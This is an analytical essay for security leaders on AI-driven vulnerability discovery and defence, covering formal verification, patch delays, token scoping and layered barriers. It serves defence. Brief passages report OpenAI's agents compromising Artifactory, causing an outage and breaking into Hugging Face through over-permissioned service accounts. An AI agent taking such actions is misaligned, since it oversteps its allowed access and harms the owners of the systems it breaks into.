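Formal verification avoids the problem of counting the bugs that remain. Someone states exactly what a program must never do, and a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof that the program never does it. Smith (2026) points out in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the method has long been too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that this change of method is necessary because AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software.

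The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many flaws but can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because even a 100-byte file can take about 10²⁴¹ forms. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into precise statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would make the test program fail.

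OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, describes about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but a program called Rocq can check them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. These fixes may be worth as much as the proofs in the short run.

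The guarantees cover only 239 starting points for tests across the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), so a program that uses a library in some other way may fall outside them. They also apply only to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, and to programs that do one thing at a time. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a promising start on x86, a proof that covers one complete Linux program of a common type. Leip's company believes it is the first such proof to be published.

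A proof of this kind might have prevented the first flaw in the OpenAI break-in. Such proofs rule out writing past the end of memory, provided they cover the decoder code that processes an uploaded photograph. They would also have to cover the version in use, since a proof for the latest libheif would not have protected a forum running an older one.

The sign-in flaw was different because it let a forum token open ChatGPT without any program crashing or mishandling its memory. To rule this out by proof, someone at OpenAI would first have had to specify that a forum token must work only on the forum, and include every service that accepts tokens in the formal model. Tolmach and Klaus argue that, as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company sells verification work, but the OpenAI case supports their argument.

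Programmers call this general kind of mistake a logic bug, meaning that software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) compares four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest worked best. So small security teams may not need elaborate tools to look for such bugs in their own code. A wrong setting shared between two companies' systems is still harder to find, because the relevant rule may not be in either company's code.

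Proofs can also rest on faulty software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified data-compression program revealed a buffer overflow in the supporting code of Lean, the language used for the proof. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this danger by working on compiled machine code, as Leip's team did, so they didn't have to trust the compiler that produced it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but takes little confidence from hearing a system called "formally verified", since people use the phrase for very different guarantees.

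### Brockman's window

In *The Defender's Window*, written in the summer of 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, Greg Brockman argues that defenders can gain the advantage if they act quickly, because AI makes old flaws easier to find, rank and fix as well as easier to exploit. OpenAI had released its strongest hacking capabilities only to defenders it trusted, but models that other companies had released for anyone to download were only a few months behind. The window is the period when defenders have better tools than most attackers, which Brockman says lasts months, not years.

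Brockman tried this on a simple static personal website. In about 15 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 issues. They included an outdated, insecure piece of software, unencrypted traffic between two hosting companies, and a missing setting that would have made it harder for others to forge email from Brockman's address. Brockman thought many of the issues probably couldn't be exploited alone but could imagine an attacker combining them with other flaws. The model then worked on repairs for about an hour, removing the outdated software and moving the site to a different host.

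The example shows that an owner can now cheaply find problems that used to require a specialist. But nobody demonstrated that any of the 13 problems gave an attacker a way in, so they aren't comparable to the flaws Hacktron exploited. Even on such a simple site, repairs took about four times as long as the search. The email protection needed longer still, because it had to be introduced in stages and the model could only begin that process. Brockman could also approve a change of host immediately, whereas a hospital that tried to move its booking site in an hour would risk canceling its patients' appointments.

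Brockman co-founded OpenAI, which sells the tools the essay recommends, including Codex and its security plugin. Brockman acknowledges that competitors sell such tools and says that the choice of product matters less than using one soon. Still, OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company had a strong reason to emphasize what the same models could do for defenders.

OpenAI has at least followed the advice itself. Brockman writes that AI models make the first assessment of almost all its security alerts, and that the company uses them to search continuously for attack paths, including accounts with too many permissions. If a thorough search of this kind had been running in July, it should have found the forum's tokens.

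### OpenAI's partnership with Hacktron

On November 6, 2026, about fifteen weeks after the break-in, OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron that covers the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services. EconoTimes does not mention a fee, a duration or any rules about publishing Hacktron's findings, so it is unclear how much access the researchers will have or whether outsiders will learn the results.

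The partnership partly fills the gap that OpenAI's bug bounty left in July. OpenAI can now permit Hacktron to examine its side of such a connection, perhaps with test accounts and internal documents. Discourse, or whichever company is on the other side, would still have to agree to tests of its servers, and some suppliers will refuse.

OpenAI made a separate arrangement with Cathedral, another security company, four days earlier. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models and work alongside OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI says it wants their "differentiated expertise and approaches". OpenAI has some of the best models in the world and unlimited permission to use them on its own systems, but it evidently still needs outsiders to suggest where to look. Most organizations can't expect to do better with a model alone.

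### Why finding a flaw is not enough

An attacker needs only one open path, so a defender has to close nearly all of them. The next table shows the effect of closing different shares of the open paths in the earlier 200-component system before an attacker arrives. The last column gives the target value above which an attack is profitable at $2 a check, ignoring fixed costs.

| Share of open paths the owner closes | Chance that at least one remains | Value at which an attack pays |
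|---|---|---|
| None | about 86% | $20,000 |
| 50% | about 63% | $40,000 |
| 90% | about 18% | $200,000 |
| 99% | about 2% | $2 million |

At the old price of $200 a check, the threshold was $2 million. Because the threshold is c ÷ q, an owner has to close 99% of open paths to restore it after a hundredfold fall in price. Closing half of them, which might take a security team all year, only raises the threshold from $20,000 to $40,000.

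The table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that attackers can find every path the owner missed. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to miss the same paths, and a path nobody can find does no harm for now. But the next model may find it, as Opus 5 succeeded where Opus 4.8 had failed. The owner therefore has to search again whenever a better model comes out.

Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. OpenAI concedes in a press release carried by the trade magazine Pipeline that a vulnerability report "does not protect an organization" until somebody has developed and deployed a fix. OpenAI is trying to automate more of this work, and in November it announced a system meant to find flaws, exploit them and develop patches, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Announces Pipeline to Find, Exploit and Patch Software Flaws* (2026). But writing a patch is often easier than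 deploying it. A hospital that receives a patch for its laboratory system has to test whether the system still works with its other software, find a time to switch the system off, and sometimes wait for the manufacturer's approval.

Publishing a fix is also risky, because AI makes it easy for attackers to compare the new code with the old. Developers who label a security fix tell attackers where to look, but distributors may overlook an unlabelled one, as Debian did with libheif's fix. A common compromise is to warn distributors privately and publish only when they are ready. This works less well when hundreds of projects have to coordinate, and AI tools that find hundreds of flaws at once will make coordination harder.

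Small organizations and volunteers have the least time for any of this. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, ended its bug bounty after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Genuine reports also take time, because a volunteer has to understand each one before changing code that millions of people depend on. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits for its security products. Credits can pay for a model's work, including draft patches, but someone still has to decide whether to accept each patch and take responsibility if it breaks something.

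OpenAI also restricts access to its most capable security models, partly to keep them from attackers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI closely monitors organizations that use Daybreak Red. Under a separate program, approved security companies can use such models on behalf of customers, who get no direct access. A bank can hire one of these companies, but a volunteer who maintains a photo library probably can't.

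### Days to exploit and days to repair

The best figures on how quickly flaws are exploited and repaired predate the models of 2026. Mandiant studied 138 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2023 and put the average time to exploit at five days, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. In Verizon's 2025 report, the repairs that organizations completed on devices at the edge of their networks took a median of 32 days. The two figures describe different sets of flaws, but attackers were faster than many defenders before AI helped either side much.

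The Hacktron case suggests that exploiting a flaw and fixing it can both now take much less time. The exploit took one night, and OpenAI and Discourse each had a fix within two days, though Debian needed weeks. But this is a single case, and companies that have just learned of a break-in work faster than usual.

Faster exploits don't harm all defenders equally. Suppose a company takes 32 days to install a fix and attackers need five days to exploit the flaw, so the company is exposed for 27 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows only slightly, to 31 days. A more careful company that installs fixes in seven days goes from two days of exposure to six. Faster exploits take away much of what the careful company gained by acting quickly, while the slow company's main problem is still its own delay.

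Attackers had exploited 97 of the 138 flaws Mandiant studied before a patch existed, so even instant patching wouldn't have been enough for most of them. Defenders can only beat such attacks by finding the flaw first or by limiting what an intruder can reach. AI may help them most with finding flaws first.

### When each side gains

Defenders gain most when one organization controls the code, the testing and the installation. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox, fix it and send the update to most users automatically, so making flaws easier to find leads fairly directly to fewer ways for attackers to get in. Defenders also gain when they can state precisely what must never happen, such as a memory error in a library, because a proof that it can't happen protects them even against attackers with better models.

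Attackers gain when a repair has to pass through several organizations, or when nobody can install it. A model that finds flaws in the airport's Windows XP machine in minutes won't help the airport if nobody can update the software that depends on that machine. In such cases AI helps attackers immediately but gives the owner only a longer list of known problems. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes security teams as already facing a growing number of weaknesses.

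The balance also depends on how quickly new flaws appear. If a company repairs 100 flaws a month while its programmers, or their coding agents, add 120, it will fall further behind however good its searches are. Brockman says OpenAI is training its models to write extremely secure code, to eliminate some kinds of flaws from new software. If that works, the number of old flaws could eventually fall, but organizations would have to replace their old code to benefit.

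In July, Discourse repaired the forums it hosted itself, and rootxharsh and colleagues reported that those customers were already protected. People who ran the software on their own servers had to rebuild it themselves, and anyone who missed the advisory was still exposed after attackers could read about the flaw.

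## What the argument implies for security leaders

Security leaders can limit how far an intruder gets with one flaw, even though they can't control when a supplier repairs its software or which AI model an attacker uses. Limiting this matters more if complexity no longer slows attackers down. For each of the nine links in the OpenAI break-in, the table lists a measure that OpenAI or one of its suppliers could have taken and an estimate of what it would have achieved in July.

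| Link | Measure | Likely effect in July | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. libheif | Search the decoder for memory errors, or prove it has none | Would have stopped the attack if the search found this flaw | Flaws the search missed |
| 2. Debian | Look for unlabelled fixes in newer versions | Would have stopped this exploit | Flaws nobody had fixed yet |
| 3. ImageMagick | Switch off photo formats the site can do without | Would have stopped this exploit | Flaws in the remaining formats |
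| 4. Discourse | Open uploads in a sandbox | Would probably have contained the intruder | A further flaw that leads out of the sandbox |
| 5. OpenAI's forum | Raise an alarm when the decoder keeps crashing | Uncertain | An exploit that works almost at once |
| 6. Sign-in system | Accept the forum's tokens only on the forum | Would have kept the intruder in the forum | Private messages and members' details |
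| 7. ChatGPT and Codex | Separate employees' work accounts from community logins | Would have protected employees | Customers' accounts |
| 8. GitHub | Limit the connector and ask for fresh approval | Would have reduced what the intruder could reach | Whatever the connector still allowed |
| 9. Internal repositories | Have a second person approve each change | Already in place | Reading the code |

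Several of these measures would have been enough on their own to keep the researchers out of OpenAI's code, but they differ in how much a defender has to know in advance. A defender has to know that the forum has a photo decoder before checking whether the decoder is missing a patch. Restricting the forum's tokens, by contrast, offers the most protection for the effort of any measure in the table, because it would have worked against anyone who took over the forum, whether through a photograph, a stolen password or a dishonest administrator.

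### Measures around the photo decoder

To isolate a decoder, engineers run it as a separate program with no network connection, no passwords and no access to the forum's files. The decoder takes one upload and returns plain pixels, which are much easier to check than a compressed photograph. In its guidance *Pattern: Safely Importing Data*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a similar arrangement, in which one part of a system converts a complex file into a simpler format before anything important opens it.

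Isolation adds a short delay to each upload, takes engineering time, and sometimes rejects a harmless but unusual file. Running a separate virtual machine for every upload gives stronger protection than a restricted program on the same server, but it costs more. Neither fixes the flaw in the decoder, and an attacker who can exploit another flaw, such as one in the operating system, might still get out.

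A sandbox also has to be switched on. Jaiswal broke into PostHog through an unprotected browser. Either a working sandbox or a machine with no route to the live database would have made the attack much less serious.

Tracking dependencies starts with an inventory, called a software bill of materials. For Discourse, the inventory would have to come from the finished container, because its own dependency files did not list libheif. A person or an AI model then has to compare each installed version with the newest one and judge whether any change fixes a security flaw. A large company may have thousands of packages, so this review is realistic only for the few dozen that open files or messages from strangers.

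The alternative is to install the developers' latest version without waiting for the distributor. This brings in unlabelled fixes automatically, along with new features that may break the site. Neither approach would have stopped Hacktron for long, since the team also found usable flaws in newer versions of libheif.

Official patching deadlines are worth meeting, but they don't solve the problem of unlabelled fixes because they only start when somebody announces a fix. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight Maturity Model* (November 2023) gives organizations 48 hours to repair critical flaws in internet-facing services, and the NCSC's guidance on vulnerability management allows five days. An organization that took its packages from Debian could have met both deadlines and still had a vulnerable decoder on July 25, because Debian did not release the repaired package until two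 weeks later.

Alerts on repeated crashes can reveal many memory attacks, because an attacker who has to guess how a server arranges its memory will often guess wrong and crash the decoder. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 photographs a day and one in 5,000 crashes the decoder by accident, an average of two crashes a day. If these accidents are independent, ten or more should happen in one day about once in 59 years, so an alarm set at ten would rarely go off falsely. Real accidents cluster, for example when a phone maker changes its camera software, so false alarms would be more common, but probably still few enough for a small team to investigate.

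Crash alerts cost little, but the main expense is having someone available to respond, even early on a Saturday, which is when the researchers took over OpenAI's forum. An alert might not have gone off in that attack, because the researchers had practiced elsewhere first and may have caused few crashes on the forum. Alerts help more when an attacker has no copy of the target to practice on, as with several of the private services in HEIF Heist.

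Larger failures deserve the same suspicion. OpenAI reports that its agents compromised Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software, and that this caused an outage in early July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Although most outages have ordinary causes, a company that restores the service without finding out why it failed may miss its best chance to catch an intruder early.

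### Measures around logins and accounts

An access token can name the service that should accept it, and every other service then has to refuse it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025), the internet standards body's advice on a system behind many "Sign in with" buttons, recommends restricting each token to one service, or to a small group if that isn't practical.

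This check is easy to program. It is harder to find every service that accepts the company's tokens, including old services that stop working when the rules get stricter. The check would not have protected the forum itself, where an intruder could still have shown members a fake login page to collect their passwords.

A company can test the restriction automatically by creating a test token for each service and trying it on all the others. For 50 services this means 2,450 attempts (50 × 49), which a script can make in minutes. The test doesn't require knowledge of image decoders, an AI model or an attack on a supplier's servers.

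Separating community logins from work accounts is a cruder measure, but it protects a company even if it has missed a flaw in its tokens. Employees would join the public forum with an account that has no special rights, and could open their work accounts only from company devices. Staff dislike keeping two accounts, and some will use the wrong one. Contractors and people who work from their own phones also need exceptions.

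The separation would have protected OpenAI's code but not its customers, whose ChatGPT accounts were open to the same attack. A company that adopts only this measure puts its own secrets ahead of its customers'. Stronger passwords or physical security keys would have done little to protect either, because the tokens on the forum's server came from members who had already logged in.

Limits on connectors reduce the damage an intruder can do with a stolen account. An administrator can decide which repositories a coding agent may open, whether it may only read or also propose changes, and how soon an unused connection expires. If an intruder steals four accounts that can each open 5% of a company's code, the intruder sees at most 20% of it.

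OpenAI would find this difficult because so much of its code is in a monorepo, and GitHub grants read access to whole repositories, not individual folders. The company would have to move its most sensitive code elsewhere, which would make work harder for the programmers who chose a single repository for its convenience. Connections with limited access also make coding agents less useful, so employees will keep asking for broader access.

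People tend to grant too much access and then forget about it. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes research on 64,024 leaked keys to Amazon's cloud service, of which 84% gave full administrator access and 88% still worked. Their median age was five years. Leaked keys probably come from careless organizations more often than careful ones, so the figures can't be generalized to all companies, but they show how bad a leak can be when nobody has reduced the key's permissions.

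AI agents can exploit the same habit of granting more permissions than necessary. According to Willison, OpenAI's agents used service accounts, the logins that programs use among themselves, with excess permissions on their way to Hugging Face. Trimming those permissions costs little in software, but somebody has to find out what each program needs, and removing the wrong permission can stop a process such as payroll.

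Fresh approval means asking the account's owner to confirm a sensitive action, even when they are already logged in. For example, an employee might have to touch a security key before Codex opens a repository for the first time. The request has to go to something the intruder doesn't control. If it appears in the same ChatGPT session, the intruder can approve it.

Asking for fresh approval interrupts work, which is a serious drawback for a coding agent that people want to leave working for hours. People who get too many requests also start accepting them without reading. In 2022, an attacker got into Uber by sending a contractor repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. Companies should therefore reserve fresh approval for a short list of actions, such as connecting a new service or opening a sensitive repository. A rule that covered only proposed changes would have blocked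 the researchers' pull request but would still have let an intruder read the code.

### Barriers that fail independently

Token restrictions and sandboxes pass Kerckhoffs's test for ciphers because they still work when the attacker knows about them. A leader can apply the same test to any proposed safeguard by asking what it would stop if the attacker had read all the documentation.

Barriers also have to fail for different reasons. Patching, vulnerability scans and severity ratings for the forum's decoder all depend on somebody recognizing a fix as a security fix and recording it correctly, so a single omission in 2025 weakened all three. The sandbox and the token restriction would have been much more independent. Discourse would have run the sandbox and OpenAI the token restriction, on different machines, and no mistake in libheif could have affected OpenAI's rules for tokens.

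The difference is large even in a simple calculation. Suppose each of two barriers fails against one attack in ten. If they fail independently, both fail together in one attack in a hundred:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose half of each barrier's failures have a shared cause, such as an administrator's password that switches off both. The shared cause defeats both barriers in 5% of attacks. In the other 95%, each barrier fails about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that both fail is:

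0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

That is more than five times as high. A third barrier with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5%, because the shared password would open that one too. Changing the password arrangements would help far more than buying the third barrier.

In the earlier cost model, cheaper checks cut the value at which an attack pays from $2 million to $20,000. Two independent barriers across every path, each stopping nine attacks in ten, would raise that value back to $2 million. With the shared password, they would raise it to only about $380,000. No real barrier has a known failure rate, and few cover every path, but the calculation suggests that barriers could restore the lost protection without anyone finding 99% of the flaws, which few security teams could do.

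National agencies have recommended this approach for years under the name zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organizations not to trust a user or device merely because of its place in the network, and to check each request before granting access. Computer Weekly's *Middle East urged to prioritise prevention as cyber workforce gap hits 300,000* (2026) carries a similar appeal for the region's security leaders to put prevention and zero trust ahead of hopes that AI will make up for missing staff.

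But zero trust can also concentrate risk. If one login system checks every request, a mistake in that system affects everything behind it. OpenAI's shared login shows this risk. A company that adopts zero trust by buying one product for all its checks may have many barriers that fail together.

### What to remove and what to keep

Security leaders are often told both to simplify and to add layers. The advice conflicts only if every component is treated as equally useful. Databases left over from a merger, like the bank's in the earlier example, are worth removing once the business can manage without them. Requiring a colleague to approve each code change adds a step for everyone, but it protected both OpenAI and Hugging Face from an intruder's proposed change.

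Some security layers do more harm than good, often because they cover too little of the system. Suppose a company with 200 components buys a security platform that adds 20 more. The number of pairs that might combine into an open path rises 21%, from 19,900 to 24,090. If the platform guards every path and stops nine in ten attacks, the number of paths an attacker can use still falls by about 88%. If it guards only a tenth of the paths, that number rises by about 10%, and the purchase makes the company less secure. Partial installation is common because budgets and enthusiasm tend to run out after the first few departments.

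The company can also simplify by separating components instead of removing them. If it retires 20 of its 200 components, it eliminates 3,790 pairs. If it keeps those 20 running but cuts every connection between them and the other 180, it eliminates 3,600. Separation is usually quicker than retirement, and nobody has to find a replacement first. But it only works if the connections are unnecessary, and a forgotten shared password can undo it.

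The best places to start are minor systems that take in material from strangers and also connect to something important, as OpenAI's forum did. A company's job-application site, customer-support tool or visitor Wi-Fi may do the same. These systems tend to get little attention because their own data isn't worth much, and the teams that run them may not know what else the logins give access to.

Central systems such as payroll matter more, but their owners already know that, and simplifying them takes years. A company can often disconnect a marketing site in a week, and switching off a feature may be even quicker. For example, a forum could stop accepting HEIF photographs. This would inconvenience some members, but many phones can send a copy in the older JPEG format.

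### Testing a path from the middle

Most security tests begin outside a system and end when the testers get in or run out of time. Testers examining OpenAI's forum in June might have spent two weeks on Discourse, found nothing and written a reassuring report. The sign-in flaw would have remained, because they would never have reached the place where it mattered.

Security tests are often better when they assume that an attacker has already got past the first barrier. A company gives its testers control of a minor system and asks how close they can get to something it cares about, such as its source code or customers' money. Testers who started with control of OpenAI's forum could have tried the tokens on their first day, without first finding a flaw in libheif.

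Suppliers complicate this kind of test, since OpenAI could not authorize unrestricted testing of Discourse's servers. But Discourse's software is public, so OpenAI could have installed its own copy, connected it to the login system with invented members, and checked what their tokens gave access to. This would not have answered every question about the real forum, such as how Discourse had configured it, but it could have exposed the most important flaw.

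A bug bounty program can use the same idea to cover the gap between OpenAI's program and Discourse's. Besides listing the systems that researchers may test, a company could give approved researchers a test token from the forum as a starting point and pay them for finding anything else the token gives access to. The company would have more reports to read, some of them worthless. But researchers would no longer have to break into an excluded server to prove their suspicion, and their legal position would be much clearer than Hacktron's was. Companies could also write permission for joint tests into new contracts, when suppliers are most willing to agree.

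Security leaders should record the results by attack path instead of as the usual list of separate flaws. Each path should have one entry, one person responsible for breaking it, and a severity based on what an attacker could reach through it. That person can then choose the easiest link to break. At OpenAI, narrowing the tokens' access took less than a day, while fully repairing libheif took several organizations many weeks.

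Leaders should admit that testers who fail to find a path may only have lacked time or imagination. A company therefore learns more from repeating the same path test after each repair and each major model release than from commissioning a bigger one every two years.

### What a board should hear

Boards often see how many flaws the security team has fixed. That number will look more impressive as AI tools find more flaws, whether or not the company is getting safer. Martins (2026), in *‘It's the AI cybersecurity apocalypse for threat actors’*, expects vulnerability discovery to explode over the next few years. A team that fixes 5,000 vulnerabilities could still leave open a path to its customers' accounts.

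An attack path is also easier for directors to understand. An executive at a company like OpenAI might report: "We assumed an attacker had taken over the forum. Our testers reached staff accounts in two hours and nobody noticed. We've fixed the login and repeated the test, and they got no further than the forum." The board would learn from this what was at stake, how fast the company would have noticed and whether its spending helped. The board could also ask how long the company would need to cancel every login token, and which connections to suppliers nobody has tested. The list of untested connections will be incomplete, but if there is no list at all, that is also important for the board to know.

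The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice*, published in April 2025, asks for formal reports to the board at least quarterly. That is often enough for tracking repairs, but it can be too slow for changes in attackers' abilities. Opus 5 succeeded in one evening where Opus 4.8 had failed. A board may therefore want to agree in advance what its security team can do without waiting for the next meeting, such as disconnecting a forum for a weekend.

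Other CISOs mostly favor moving away from checklists. In *Standard Chartered Group CISO on AI, Cyber Risk and Banking Security* (Poireault, 2026), Cezary Piekarski of the bank Standard Chartered argues that banking CISOs must look beyond regulatory compliance. The OpenAI case supports him, because an auditor could have approved the forum and the login system separately without asking how they worked together. *Under Armour Global CISO on AI Transformation and Security Leadership* (Maundrill, 2026) describes how Alex Attumalil aligns security with the sportswear company's business goals. Path tests suit that approach too, since they begin with what the business would lose.

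The sources disagree more about where to spend money. Nagesh Konduru, who founded the security company Banyan Cloud, told Gulf News' *Tell Me Why cyber resilience is the need of the hour* that "no matter what, you'll be hacked", so what matters is how fast a company can detect an attack and recover. The Middle East appeal emphasizes prevention instead. Martins is more optimistic than either and thinks technology chiefs can beat hackers by using AI themselves.

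How much a company should spend on prevention versus recovery depends on what an intruder wants. A hospital can restore its booking system from a backup, and doing so quickly may save lives. But if an intruder had stolen OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, OpenAI could not have made them secret again. A company that mainly worries about stolen information should therefore spend more on barriers and narrow permissions, while one that mainly worries about interruptions should spend more on recovery. Konduru, who wants companies to start with their data and work outward, might well agree. Konduru also warns that a single excessive permission can expose resources across an organization.

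### Old equipment and many countries

A telecom group such as Nair's has less freedom to simplify than OpenAI. Phone networks still use SS7, a set of protocols from the 1970s and 1980s that lets operators exchange calls, text messages and details of roaming customers. Its designers assumed that anyone connected to the network was a trustworthy phone company. An operator can't drop SS7 while its customers use older phones or travel to networks that need it, and the text menus that many Africans use for mobile money rely on the same generation of technology.

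PwC believes Africa is especially exposed because companies have connected old platforms to modern cloud services, and each connection is a potential attack path. It adds that security teams responsible for several connected markets lack the depth to monitor them properly. PwC sells advice on these problems, but its description fits a large telecom group well. Konduru sees an advantage for the Middle East, where many organizations moved straight to newer technology without decades of old systems. Some African businesses may have the same advantage, though a phone company with millions of customers on basic handsets probably doesn't.

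A group that can't replace old equipment can still isolate it. A filter in front of the SS7 network can reject messages that a foreign operator has no legitimate reason to send. Engineers can put a small, well-tested gateway between an old billing system and the cloud and close every other route. These filters need maintenance and will sometimes block real customers, who may lose service abroad. They also don't stop an attacker who already has an administrator's login.

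Telecom companies also depend heavily on suppliers for repairs, because they can seldom fix a flaw in their switching equipment alone. Telecom Live's *Airtel reviews vendor systems amid AI findings* reports that Randeep Sekhon, chief technology officer of Airtel Africa's Indian parent, Bharti Airtel, has said the company is talking to suppliers about weaknesses that AI tools may reveal. That is sensible, but an operator can also limit what flawed equipment can reach while it waits for a repair. New contracts could require suppliers to provide an inventory of components, repair serious flaws by a fixed date and accept joint tests.

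Companies that operate in many countries face a harder choice. If each national business buys its own systems, a small central team has to understand a dozen different networks, and local weaknesses can stay hidden for years. A common design is much easier to inspect and repair, but one flaw in it may expose the business in every country at once. The independence calculation shows the risk of this kind of shared failure.

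A reasonable compromise is to share the design but keep access separate. Each country would run the same well-understood systems with its own administrators, passwords and encryption keys, and no administrator's login would work in another country by default. In an emergency, central staff could get temporary access with a second person's approval. This would slow some repairs, and a flaw in the common software would still need fixing everywhere. But an attacker who stole one country's credentials would have to start again in the next, and the central team would already have seen the first attack.

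If money is short, the group could start with the systems that can move customers' money and the minor systems that share a login with them. Testing whether a token from a customer-support site gives access to the mobile-money system costs far less than replacing a national phone network, and could prevent a more damaging attack.
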